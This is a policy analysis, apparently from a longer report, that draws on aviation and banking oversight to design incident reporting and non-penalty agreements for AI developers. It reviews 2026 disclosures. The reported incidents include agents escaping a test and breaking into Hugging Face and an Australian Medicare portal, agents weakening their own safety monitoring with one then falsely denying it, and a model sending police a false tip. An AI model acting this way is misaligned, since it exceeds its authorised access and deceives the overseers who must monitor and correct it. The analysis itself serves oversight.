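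The committee also excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, crime, drug or alcohol problems, and deliberate falsification. If the committee suspects crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA may use the whole report as evidence, and the employer may use it for discipline. For most other excluded reports, the FAA may use only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. This allows derivative use but not direct use, as the previous section used those terms.

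The employee gives up much of the anonymity that the ASRS offers, but the committee can investigate the event and recommend a repair. The company can refuse to make it, but the programme must then record why. In the first half of 2026, members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which supports such programmes at charter and business operators, filed 760 reports. For 703 of them (92 percent), the authorities had no other evidence of the event. These reports cover only one part of the industry, but they suggest that the programme mostly brings in information the FAA would not otherwise have.

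Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines search recordings of routine flights for warning signs such as overly steep descents. The airline keeps the data on individual flights and sends the FAA summary statistics, along with a note of each corrective action. Airlines and pilots' unions tried this in a demonstration programme from 1995, but said they wouldn't continue without a regulation to protect them. The resulting regulation, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), bars the FAA from using the data to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. If an airline ignores a hazard in its data, the FAA can withdraw approval of the airline's programme, which ends protection for new data but not for data already collected.

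The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) protects the company itself, so it is the closest model for an AI developer's self-report. According to the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), the agency accepts a disclosure only if it meets five conditions:

- The company told the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the apparent violation, and before the FAA learned of it elsewhere.
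- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It doesn't call into question whether the company is qualified to operate.
- The company immediately stopped the conduct that caused it.
- The company has a plan and a schedule to prevent a repeat, including an audit to check that the plan worked.

If the FAA accepts the disclosure, it takes no action against the company. If it rejects the disclosure, it can generally use the entire text as evidence. Filing is therefore risky, and a company may decide not to report a borderline case. The FAA also normally refuses disclosures that a company makes during an inspection or because it expects one.

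| | ASRS | ASAP | FOQA | VDRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Anyone in aviation | Employees of member companies | Aircraft recorders | Companies |
| Recipient | NASA | Committee of company, employees and FAA | The airline, with summaries for the FAA | FAA |
| Deadline | 10 days | Flexible | None, as collection is continuous | 24 hours after detection |
| Protection | No fine or suspension, but a finding is possible | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report | No FAA enforcement based on the data | No FAA action against the company |
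| Main exceptions | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a violation in the past five years | Reckless or intentional acts, crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification | Criminal or deliberate acts | Reckless or intentional acts, late reports, no adequate repair |

### Southwest Airlines

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to check the fuselages of older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines found that it had missed this check on 46 aircraft, and it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day.

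FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft, but the inspector didn't order it to. He encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure, which at the time brought a letter of correction instead of a fine, and the FAA accepted it on 19 March. The Transportation Department inspector general's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008) found that Southwest flew the aircraft another 1,451 times in the eight days after it first told the FAA, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. In its formal disclosure, Southwest said it was complying with the rule, though the inspector knew it wasn't. When the airline checked the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them.

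The watchdog blamed the FAA's controls as well as the inspector. The inspector could accept and close a disclosure alone, and no rule required his manager to review it. The Southwest manager who handled disclosures had worked for him at the FAA and had moved to the airline within two weeks. The FAA had also accepted several earlier disclosures about missed safety directives without making sure that Southwest had fixed the cause. Southwest violated four directives eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008.

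Another FAA inspector had been raising concerns about the airline since 2003. After he objected to the handling of the 2007 disclosure, someone anonymously filed a complaint against him, and managers took him off his oversight duties for five months. They only transferred the principal inspector to another office.

In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million. The same day, Representative James Oberstar accused the agency of a "cozy relationship" with airlines, AIN (2008) reported. Southwest vowed to fight the fine. Its executives said the airline had discovered and reported the lapse, which had never endangered a flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southwest encounters new safety problem*.

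The FAA knew about the missed checks within a day, so the disclosure itself didn't hide anything. But the inspector treated reporting the problem as if it had solved it. This didn't help the airline either, because the FAA sought a fine a year later despite the protection the airline thought it had gained.

The watchdog made eight recommendations, and the FAA agreed to carry out six in full. It refused to rotate supervisory inspectors and only partly accepted the recommendation for an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. Current rules require a senior manager to agree before an inspector accepts or closes a disclosure. A 2012 law requires the FAA to check whether an inspector has already found, or the company has already disclosed, a violation with the same root causes. If a company's record shows a pattern on one issue, the FAA can refuse further disclosures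 about it.

### Compulsory reporting with protection in Europe

The American programmes are mostly voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) instead requires certain aviation workers and organisations to report listed events, and lets anyone report other hazards. The list is in a separate regulation, according to guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. A list like this spares people from judging whether an event was "significant", which the US definition of a control incident requires.

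The regulation also generally bars employers from punishing staff for what they report. National authorities must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report. Neither protection applies if the person acted with wilful misconduct, or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may be able to bring a case even where the aviation authority can't.

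In its review, the European Commission credits the regulation with increasing the number and quality of reports, but describes difficulties with "just culture", the principle that authorities and employers should tolerate honest mistakes but not gross negligence. Managers can quietly blame staff in many ways, even when the law requires the airline not to. The review suggests that a duty to report and lenient treatment can coexist, though the Commission was assessing a law it had itself proposed.

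### What the number of reports can't show

In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation's members filed fewer reports as the year went on, but the count alone doesn't show why. According to AIN (2025), the foundation considered seasonal effects, better training, safer flying, and lower employee participation as explanations. AIN thought lower participation could be the more likely cause, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation took the decline as an encouraging sign of safer operations but planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

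Some groups also report more than others. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5 percent of the ASRS's early reports but only about 3 percent in March 1996 and again in February 2026, though they hadn't stopped making mistakes. In February 2026, mechanics sent 260 reports and airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, but these counts are a poor measure of how often each group makes mistakes.

To estimate how often an event happens, an overseer needs a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Such collisions often leave physical traces, and several separate systems record them, whereas most AI near misses leave traces only in the developer's own logs.

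Flight data programmes suggest a better way to measure incidents. A developer could search all its agent logs for defined events, such as attempts to use a password the agent hadn't been given, and send the overseer the rate per thousand tasks. The overseer would need to check a random sample of logs, because the developer would control both the search and the result. The overseer should also avoid ranking developers by how many incidents they report, since the most honest developer would probably rank worst.

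### What is different about AI

The FAA's waiver is valuable because the FAA can fine airlines and ground pilots. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has no general power to penalise developers, so it has little to waive. A similar waiver for AI developers would have to come from bodies that can penalise them, such as state attorneys general. Aviation's reporting programmes restrict the FAA and sometimes the employer, but injured passengers can still sue.

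A neutral recipient is also hard to find. NASA is in a different part of government from the FAA and doesn't regulate airlines. The AI testing centre doesn't regulate developers either, but it is in the same department as the bureau that made Anthropic take two models offline in June 2026. A body outside the Commerce Department, legally barred from passing identified reports to enforcers, would be closer to the NASA arrangement.

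NASA's reputation alone doesn't ensure that companies will take part. It also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. There are so few frontier AI developers that one refusal would leave a large gap. The same paper points out that AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing, and that they have almost no unions to represent employees on a joint committee.

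It also warns that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of penalties deters the candour people need to learn from mistakes. Aviation handles this by running several programmes and leaving accidents and crimes to investigators. An AI overseer could do the same, with a protected channel for near misses and lesser incidents and ordinary investigation for events that cause serious harm.

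### Protecting employees, companies or both

In the previous section's example, an engineer switched off a monitor to speed up a test, and an AI agent then used a password it had found to enter a supplier's server. The engineer and her employer face different risks. She could lose her job or face a claim that she broke a confidentiality agreement. She has no professional licence that a regulator could suspend, so the FAA's promise to pilots would do little to protect her. The company could face fines, lawsuits and orders to withdraw its model.

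To protect employees, an agreement would have to bar the developer from dismissing, demoting or suing anyone for reporting to the overseer in good faith, and from trying to find out who did. Staff could report their own mistakes as well as other people's, which whistleblower rules often don't cover. The ASRS's ten days would be a reasonable deadline for filing a report.

The agreement should also define a deliberate act. The FAA treats conduct as intentional if the person knew that a rule prohibited it. By that standard, the engineer would lose her protection if she knew the developer had a written rule against switching off monitors, but would keep it if the rules were vague, as they probably are for much of this work.

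If the agreement protected only employees, though, the company would have a reason to discourage them from reporting, since each report could lead to action against it. It might keep fewer records or tell fewer people about tests.

Protection for companies could follow the VDRP, with some changes. The company would tell the overseer within 24 hours of detecting an incident, stop the agent or test that caused it, and agree on a repair and an audit. Two officials would have to accept the report, and at least one would check that the conduct had stopped, to avoid repeating the FAA's mistake with Southwest. The VDRP's reporting period starts when the company detects the violation, which rewards a company for not looking. The ASRS wording is better because the period can also start when the person should have known. Under that wording, a developer whose monitors flagged the break-in on Monday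 couldn't start counting from the day somebody read the alert.

The VDRP's test for intentional conduct should apply to people at the company, not to the model. A model may plan a break-in step by step, and its reasoning trace may show this. If the model's own planning counted as intent, the agreement would exclude many of the incidents it exists to uncover. Conduct should count as intentional only if someone at the company ordered the action, or knew the agent was likely to take it and let the test continue. A repeat should mean an incident with the same root cause, even in a newer model, because otherwise a developer could claim a clean record with every release.

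If the agreement protected only the company, the company could report the break-in, blame the engineer and dismiss her. Her colleagues would learn to keep quiet, and the company would have less to report. Any no-penalty window that covers only companies has this weakness, so it is worth checking whether the 12-month window that a US task force has proposed also protects employees.

An AI agreement should therefore protect both employees who report and companies that disclose, and the FAA's rules show how to connect the two protections. To qualify for protection, a company must normally disclose a violation before the FAA learns of it. But if the FAA learned of it from an employee's ASAP report, the company can still disclose it and qualify. An AI overseer could likewise tell the developer about an employee's report and then give it 24 hours to file its own disclosure. The developer would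 then have less reason to silence its staff. In a team of five, however, even telling the developer that a report exists could reveal who sent it, so the overseer should ask the employee first.

The VDRP can also cover individuals if they tell their employer immediately, the company promptly tells the FAA, and the violation was unintentional and resulted from a fault in the company's procedures. The engineer might qualify under a similar rule if the company let anyone switch off a monitor without a second person's approval. The overseer would then require the company to change that procedure, which would do more to prevent another break-in than punishing her.

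## What happened in 2026 to AI companies that reported their own incidents

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers or used them without permission. An airline can read the FAA's terms before it discloses a violation, but the AI companies had no comparable terms. Governments responded to the disclosures with rebukes, subpoenas and a demand for faster reports. In November, the White House task force that had demanded faster reports recommended leniency, though it is unclear whether AI developers would benefit.

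### What the companies disclosed

In July, OpenAI said its agents had escaped from an internal security test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, Hugging Face separately described an attack in which an autonomous agent got into its live systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and credentials.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed further cases weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken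 the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

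Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

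In late September Anthropic discovered more incidents, including the visa applications described in the first section. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on Thursday 8 October. On Friday it told the White House task force about the incidents and, late that day, published a report. The report also covered a false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic called the impact of these incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

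Federal law probably didn't require much of this reporting. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that US law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Under narrower rules, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

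### The demand of 9 October

The White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded on the day Anthropic contacted it. Its leaders described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to offer help to anyone harmed. They also said that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional".

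*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the statement cited no law requiring developers to report. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the September accord, whose pledges are voluntary. It set no penalty. It also didn't define "incident" or "immediately", so a developer that wanted to comply would have had to guess whether a near miss counted and whether three days was too slow.

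The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. The White House said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

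Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, got the job of building a reporting system for AI developers. Stan reports that the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. On 12 November Michael was still describing progress on national standards for these reports, so for at least a month companies faced a demand for immediate reports without a finished system for making them.

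The membership of the task force is a bigger problem than the missing system. Another of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company reports an incident to the task force, it is also telling the head of an agency that is investigating it. The FAA avoids this conflict by having NASA receive pilots' reports. Developers also have to consider that Michael's own department, the Pentagon, is a possible customer. Michael's system could still address both concerns by limiting who sees the reports and what they may do with them, but the October announcements included no such limits.

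### Subpoenas, complaints and planned investigations

In mid-October, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it had begun in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic thinks the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

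Merken and Scarcella explain that the FTC can pursue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, such as concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about its safeguards. A candid incident report is useful in such a case because it shows when the company learned of a weakness, and FTC lawyers can compare that date with what the company was telling its customers at the time. The FTC's power also makes silence riskier, because hiding a known weakness can itself be the deceptive practice. A company that has described its safeguards accurately therefore has less to fear from reporting than one that has oversold them.

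Philadelphia and Australia complained mostly about delay. The Philadelphia police had marked the false tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

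Australia then took a step towards compulsory reporting. On 10 November Albanese said his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), officials will consider fixed deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The review created no duty to report and set no start date.

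The European Commission has been slower but has stronger powers. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission has no power to punish the companies for the events they disclosed, but the companies may have to fight a case to establish that.

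### The recommendation of 12 November

The task force met again privately on 12 November and took a much softer line. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, relays an anonymous official's account of the meeting. Task force officials told agencies that their old standards for acting on cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing critical information. They urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. The article presents this as a reversal, because the task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences a month earlier.

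Accounts of the meeting disagree about whom the recommendation would protect:

- 金融界 describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from a French technology site, goes further and describes it as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.
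- Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026) summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. It also describes at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.
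- Reuters worked from an administration spokesperson's statement. In its account, the task force discussed freedom from legal consequences for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. It treats reporting standards for AI developers as a separate subject and doesn't mention 12 months.

The question can't be settled without the text of the recommendation. The think tank's version is the most detailed and could explain why the others disagree. If the recommendation offers flexibility to any company that reports a cyber incident in good faith, one journalist could reasonably emphasise the victims and another the developers. But that version comes from a summary of a newsletter, and the summary opens with companies "affected by" attacks, which most readers would take to mean the victims.

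The answer makes a large difference to a developer. This table applies three possible readings to events from 2026 and to one invented case:

| Report | Protects only victims of AI-driven attacks | Protects only developers reporting their own models | Protects anyone who reports a cyber incident in good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports that its agents broke into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
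| Hugging Face reports the same break-in | Yes | No | Yes |
| A power company reports an attack by a criminal's AI agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic reports the visa applications | No | Perhaps | Probably not |

Even under the broadest reading, an agency could easily decide that the visa applications in the last row were not a cyber incident, because they involved no intrusion.

It is also unclear when the 12 months start. 金融界's account seems to describe a fixed period beginning in November 2026, after which an agency could return to its old policy. Newsroom America's wording could also mean that each company gets at least 12 months of flexibility after it reports. Under the first reading, a developer that reports in October 2027 might get only a few weeks of leniency before the agency can act on what it has learned. A no-penalty window therefore needs the same clause as a law that expires,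 one that keeps earlier reports protected after the window closes.

A limit on liability also leaves some liability in place. It could be a lower fine, a warning instead of a fine, or a rule that agencies act only in serious cases. The accounts by 金融界 and Newsroom America describe relief for companies and don't mention their employees, so an engineer who reports her own mistake couldn't rely on it.

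### Which responses the companies brought on themselves

A company deciding whether to report an incident needs to know which of these responses the reporting companies could have avoided by staying silent. Some would have come anyway, because victims or researchers already knew what had happened.

| Response | Likely without the company's report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debate in Congress after the attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Hugging Face gave its own account |
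| FTC investigation of OpenAI | Probably | It began in the summer, and the best-known incident had a victim able to complain |
| FTC investigation of Anthropic | Unclear | It began before the October disclosures, but Anthropic had been disclosing break-ins since 30 July |
| Task force's demand of 9 October | No | The task force issued it in response to Anthropic's call that day |
| Complaint by the Philadelphia police | No | The police had dismissed the tip as spam |
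| Australian criticism of OpenAI | Unclear | The government might eventually have found the breach itself |
| European Commission's planned investigations | Unclear | Both companies' disclosures gave it facts, but some incidents were public from other sources |

These judgements are rough because none of the authorities has published a full account of what prompted it to act. The demand of 9 October is the clearest case. A month of rebukes and statements that sounded compulsory began when a company called the government about forms that the State Department had not processed.

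Anthropic could probably have kept the visa applications quiet for a long time. It reported them, and a group that includes the head of the FTC publicly accused it of fraudulent use of government systems. This is awkward for overseers, because they can learn about events like these only from the company.

On the other hand, the known consequences were moderate. The October disclosures drew criticism, a demand to repair the damage and more questions. None of the official responses described here was a fine or a lawsuit, although the FTC and the European Commission could still impose penalties. Anthropic may also have benefited from coming forward. If a journalist had discovered the visa applications first, the same officials could have accused it of concealing them, and the FTC would have had a stronger argument that it had deceived its customers.

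Most of the criticism was about lateness, which might usefully lead companies to report faster. But officials did not distinguish between the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to report it. Anthropic told the State Department within about two weeks of discovering the incidents. That would have met California's ordinary 15-day deadline, if the law had applied, but would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the FAA's 24-hour deadline. Most of the delay came before that discovery, while the visa applications from May and August went unnoticed in Anthropic's records.

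If officials treat slow detection as harshly as slow reporting, they discourage companies from searching their old logs. A company that reviews a year of records will find old incidents, and each will look as if it was reported after a long delay. OpenAI was in this position in October, when most of its 19 published cases were already several months old. The rule recommended in the previous section, which starts the reporting period when a company should have known of an incident, is sensible for new incidents but harsh for a first search through old logs. An agreement could solve this by giving a developer a one-off period, perhaps of 90 days, to report anything it finds from before the agreement began. The overseer would treat those reports as on time unless the developer had already known about the incidents and hidden them.

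### Who can ignore the recommendation

Reuters describes the task force as advisory, so each agency can decide for itself whether to be lenient with companies that report incidents. Ferguson attended the November meeting and could ask the FTC to follow the task force's advice. But days after the companies signed the September accord, the FTC signalled that it would take legal action against AI companies over product safety, and it demanded testimony weeks later. A developer would want a written statement from the FTC itself before assuming those plans had changed.

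The recommendation also covers only regulatory liability, not criminal cases. Merken and Scarcella explain that prosecutors could use existing fraud and computer crime laws against a company by arguing that it recklessly or knowingly let its system break the law. The task force, which has a subcommittee on law enforcement, told companies in its October statement to cooperate fully with investigators, but it has not said whether prosecutors may use what companies report.

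A federal body can't waive the powers of states or foreign regulators, or the rights of private plaintiffs. California, for instance, can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its AI safety law.

It is hard to predict whether private plaintiffs would win. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. A court may also have to divide the blame between the developer and the customer who deployed the model, since both affect how it behaves. But developers would find it harder to blame customers for many of the 2026 incidents, which happened in the developers' own tests. A cautious lawyer could therefore see more risk in reporting a test that went wrong than in reporting a customer's misuse.

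*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies over hacks by their models during testing, and to push for new rules. Republicans complained that the federal government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Neither position fits well with a year of leniency.

Winning over one agency at a time will probably do little for a developer when several parties can act on its report. Suppose that the FTC, a state attorney general, the European Commission and a private plaintiff each have an independent 0.15 chance of acting. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 0.48. If the recommendation persuades the FTC to stand down completely, the chance falls to 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39. In the first section's example, reporting is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.3, so the company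 still stays silent. It would report only if a second party also stood down, which would bring the chance to about 0.28. The numbers are invented, and a plaintiff may cost a company far more than a regulator would.

The recommendation may not last either. The task force went from threatening companies to offering them leniency in less than five weeks, and it could reverse itself again after the next serious incident. Its 120 days run out around 12 February 2027, about nine months before the end of a 12-month period that began in November 2026. Agencies that accept the advice should therefore publish their own policies, with dates, so that companies don't have to rely on the task force. Newsroom America also mentions a government plan to publish an overview of the laws that apply to American AI developers. That would at least help companies list the parties that could still act against them.

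### Whether companies now report less

Nobody can yet measure whether the official responses made companies less willing to report. OpenAI kept publishing after 9 October, with four more incidents by the 16th and the two monitoring cases on the 20th. This is only weak evidence that the task force's demand didn't deter it, since OpenAI may already have been preparing those reports. The demand also gave companies reasons both to report and to stay silent, because it made coming forward riskier and being caught not reporting riskier too.

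Counting published reports won't answer the question, for the same reasons as in aviation. The number could also fall because companies were reporting confidentially to Michael's new system instead.

Two other figures would be more informative. The first is how long a company takes to report an incident after discovering it, which an overseer could measure by requiring both dates on the form. The second is the share of known incidents that outsiders reveal before the company does. If that share rises while researchers, victims and government testers search no harder than before, companies have probably become less candid. GovAI's brief, which traced how the public learned of recent incidents, would give a rough starting point for 2026. Because there are so few developers, one company publishing a large batch of old cases could change either figure, so an overseer would need several years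 of data before judging any particular promise.

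## Rules for the overseer's own staff

An overseer can keep its promises only if the people who handle the information keep them too. Suppose an evaluator at a government testing institute studies a developer's unreleased model and the reasoning traces from its failed tests. She could send a trace to a journalist, trade shares on what she has learned, bet on the model's release date in a prediction market, or join a rival and take the developer's methods with her. Her political superiors could also ask for a briefing and use it to help or hurt the company.

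### What US bank examiners may not do

Bank examiners face similar temptations, and giving in to some of them is a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*, an examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans without permission can go to prison for up to a year. The law has exceptions for court orders and for Congress. It covers private examiners as well as public ones, which makes it a useful model for commercial AI auditors. But it is narrow, and leaking an examiner's low opinion of a bank's managers would not violate it. An AI version would have to list what developers most need to protect, such as model weights, reasoning traces and incident reports.

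An examiner also commits a crime by accepting a loan or gift from a bank she examines. The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Acceptance of loan or gratuity by financial institution examiner* include up to a year in prison, an extra fine equal to the money she received, and disqualification from the job. A bank employee who offers the loan or gift breaks a separate law. The Federal Reserve's 2005 policy *Examination Personnel* prohibits accepting even a $15 sweatshirt. For an AI evaluator, an equivalent gift might be free computing credits or early access to a product for personal use.

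The OCC, which regulates national banks, bars its staff from owning securities in almost all commercial banks, including those that other agencies supervise. The ban, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional rules for Office of the Comptroller of the Currency employees*, also applies to spouses and minor children, and it covers options and bets that a share price will fall. Staff may own diversified funds, but not funds that concentrate on financial services. OCC examiners generally can't borrow from national banks either, though they may have a credit card or a home mortgage on the same terms as the public. An examiner who has a dispute with her card issuer must notify her supervisor in writing and recuse herself from work on that bank.

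The Federal Reserve requires its examiners to report at least once a year on their investments, debts, outside jobs and any close relatives who work at financial institutions. Managers use these reports to decide who may examine which bank. A new examiner who owns prohibited shares usually has 90 days to sell them.

Congress added a one-year employment ban in 2004. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) applies it to anyone who had continuing, lead responsibility for examining a bank during at least two of her last twelve months at the Federal Reserve. For a year after leaving, she can't knowingly accept pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant. If she does, she faces a fine of up to $250,000, an industry ban of up to five years, or both. The Federal Reserve's chair can waive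 the restriction in individual cases.

The ban leaves out many people who see sensitive material. The agencies explained in the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) that it doesn't cover a specialist who leads a single review, such as one of a bank's information systems, or an examiner who makes only short visits. They reasoned that such people are unlikely to form a close relationship with the bank. That reasoning suits a rule against favouritism but not one meant to protect secrets, since a specialist can learn a valuable secret in an afternoon. A senior examiner can also immediately join a consulting firm that advises her old bank, as long as she does no work for that bank herself.

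### The Goldman Sachs leak

In 2014 a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York joined a Goldman Sachs team that advised banks. The New York Fed had told him in writing that, until February 2015, he couldn't work for one of the banks he had examined. Goldman was advising that bank and put him on the work anyway. He also had confidential supervisory documents, some from a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed. The leak came to light in September 2014, after he shared confidential material with colleagues at Goldman. The firm alerted regulators and fired him and his manager.

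The former examiner and his source both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour charge of stealing government property. The examiner received two years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and his source received one year's probation and a $2,000 fine. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. It also agreed to a three-year pause on new consulting work that would need the department's permission to disclose confidential information.

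The restriction on the former examiner depended on his new employer, Goldman, to enforce it, and Goldman didn't. Even a perfectly enforced restriction wouldn't have stopped his friend from sending him documents. The leak was discovered because people at Goldman noticed it, so similar leaks to less alert firms may have gone undiscovered.

An AI agreement should therefore bind the companies that might receive leaked information as well as the overseer's staff. Each participating developer could promise not to seek or use another developer's confidential material, to keep people it hires from the overseer away from related work, and to report any leaked material within a day. The penalty for breaking these promises should fall mainly on the company, because a $5,000 fine would hardly deter someone who expects to earn many times that at a frontier developer.

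### Capture through jobs and familiarity

Even an examiner who never leaks anything can become too lenient. If she hopes to work for a bank, she may avoid annoying its managers. That hope can also make her stricter, since being demanding shows future employers how well she knows the rules. Employment bans mostly address leniency.

Familiarity can lead to capture even when no one wants a job with the developer. An examiner who spends years with the same managers may start to see problems as they do and find it awkward to accuse them of hiding something. Old working relationships can make this worse, as at Southwest Airlines, where the manager who handled disclosures had once worked for the FAA inspector. AI evaluators are especially exposed because they often need the developer to explain how its model works. If they accept the company's account of which failures matter, they may never test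 for others.

Each of the usual remedies costs some expertise:

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating staff between companies | A new lead has no friendships or past decisions to protect | The new lead has to learn the company's systems, which may change before she has finished |
| Outside review of a sample of cases | Reviewers can spot findings that the overseer softened or dropped | Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many have ties to developers |
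| A separate team that challenges findings | Evaluators have to defend their conclusions to colleagues with no relationship to the company | Specialists spend time rechecking work instead of doing new tests |
| Examining one issue at every company | Unusual leniency towards one company becomes visible | Staff learn less about each company, and each person knows more companies' secrets |

Large bank regulators can afford these costs more easily than an AI overseer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest bank groups. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for about 33 people, or fewer than seven for each of the five developers with announced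 agreements, and leave nothing for computing power. The $300,000 figure is a guess, but even at half that cost the teams would be smaller than the Federal Reserve's.

Every two or three years, a small overseer should change the person who leads the work on each developer and signs the findings. It should let technical specialists stay longer to preserve the team's knowledge. Staggering the moves would keep a developer from facing an entirely new team. The challenge team could be two people from other assignments who review only serious findings and cases where the evaluators decided to take no action. The no-action cases matter because they will contain most of a lenient evaluator's mistakes.

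### Shares, jobs and clearances at an AI overseer

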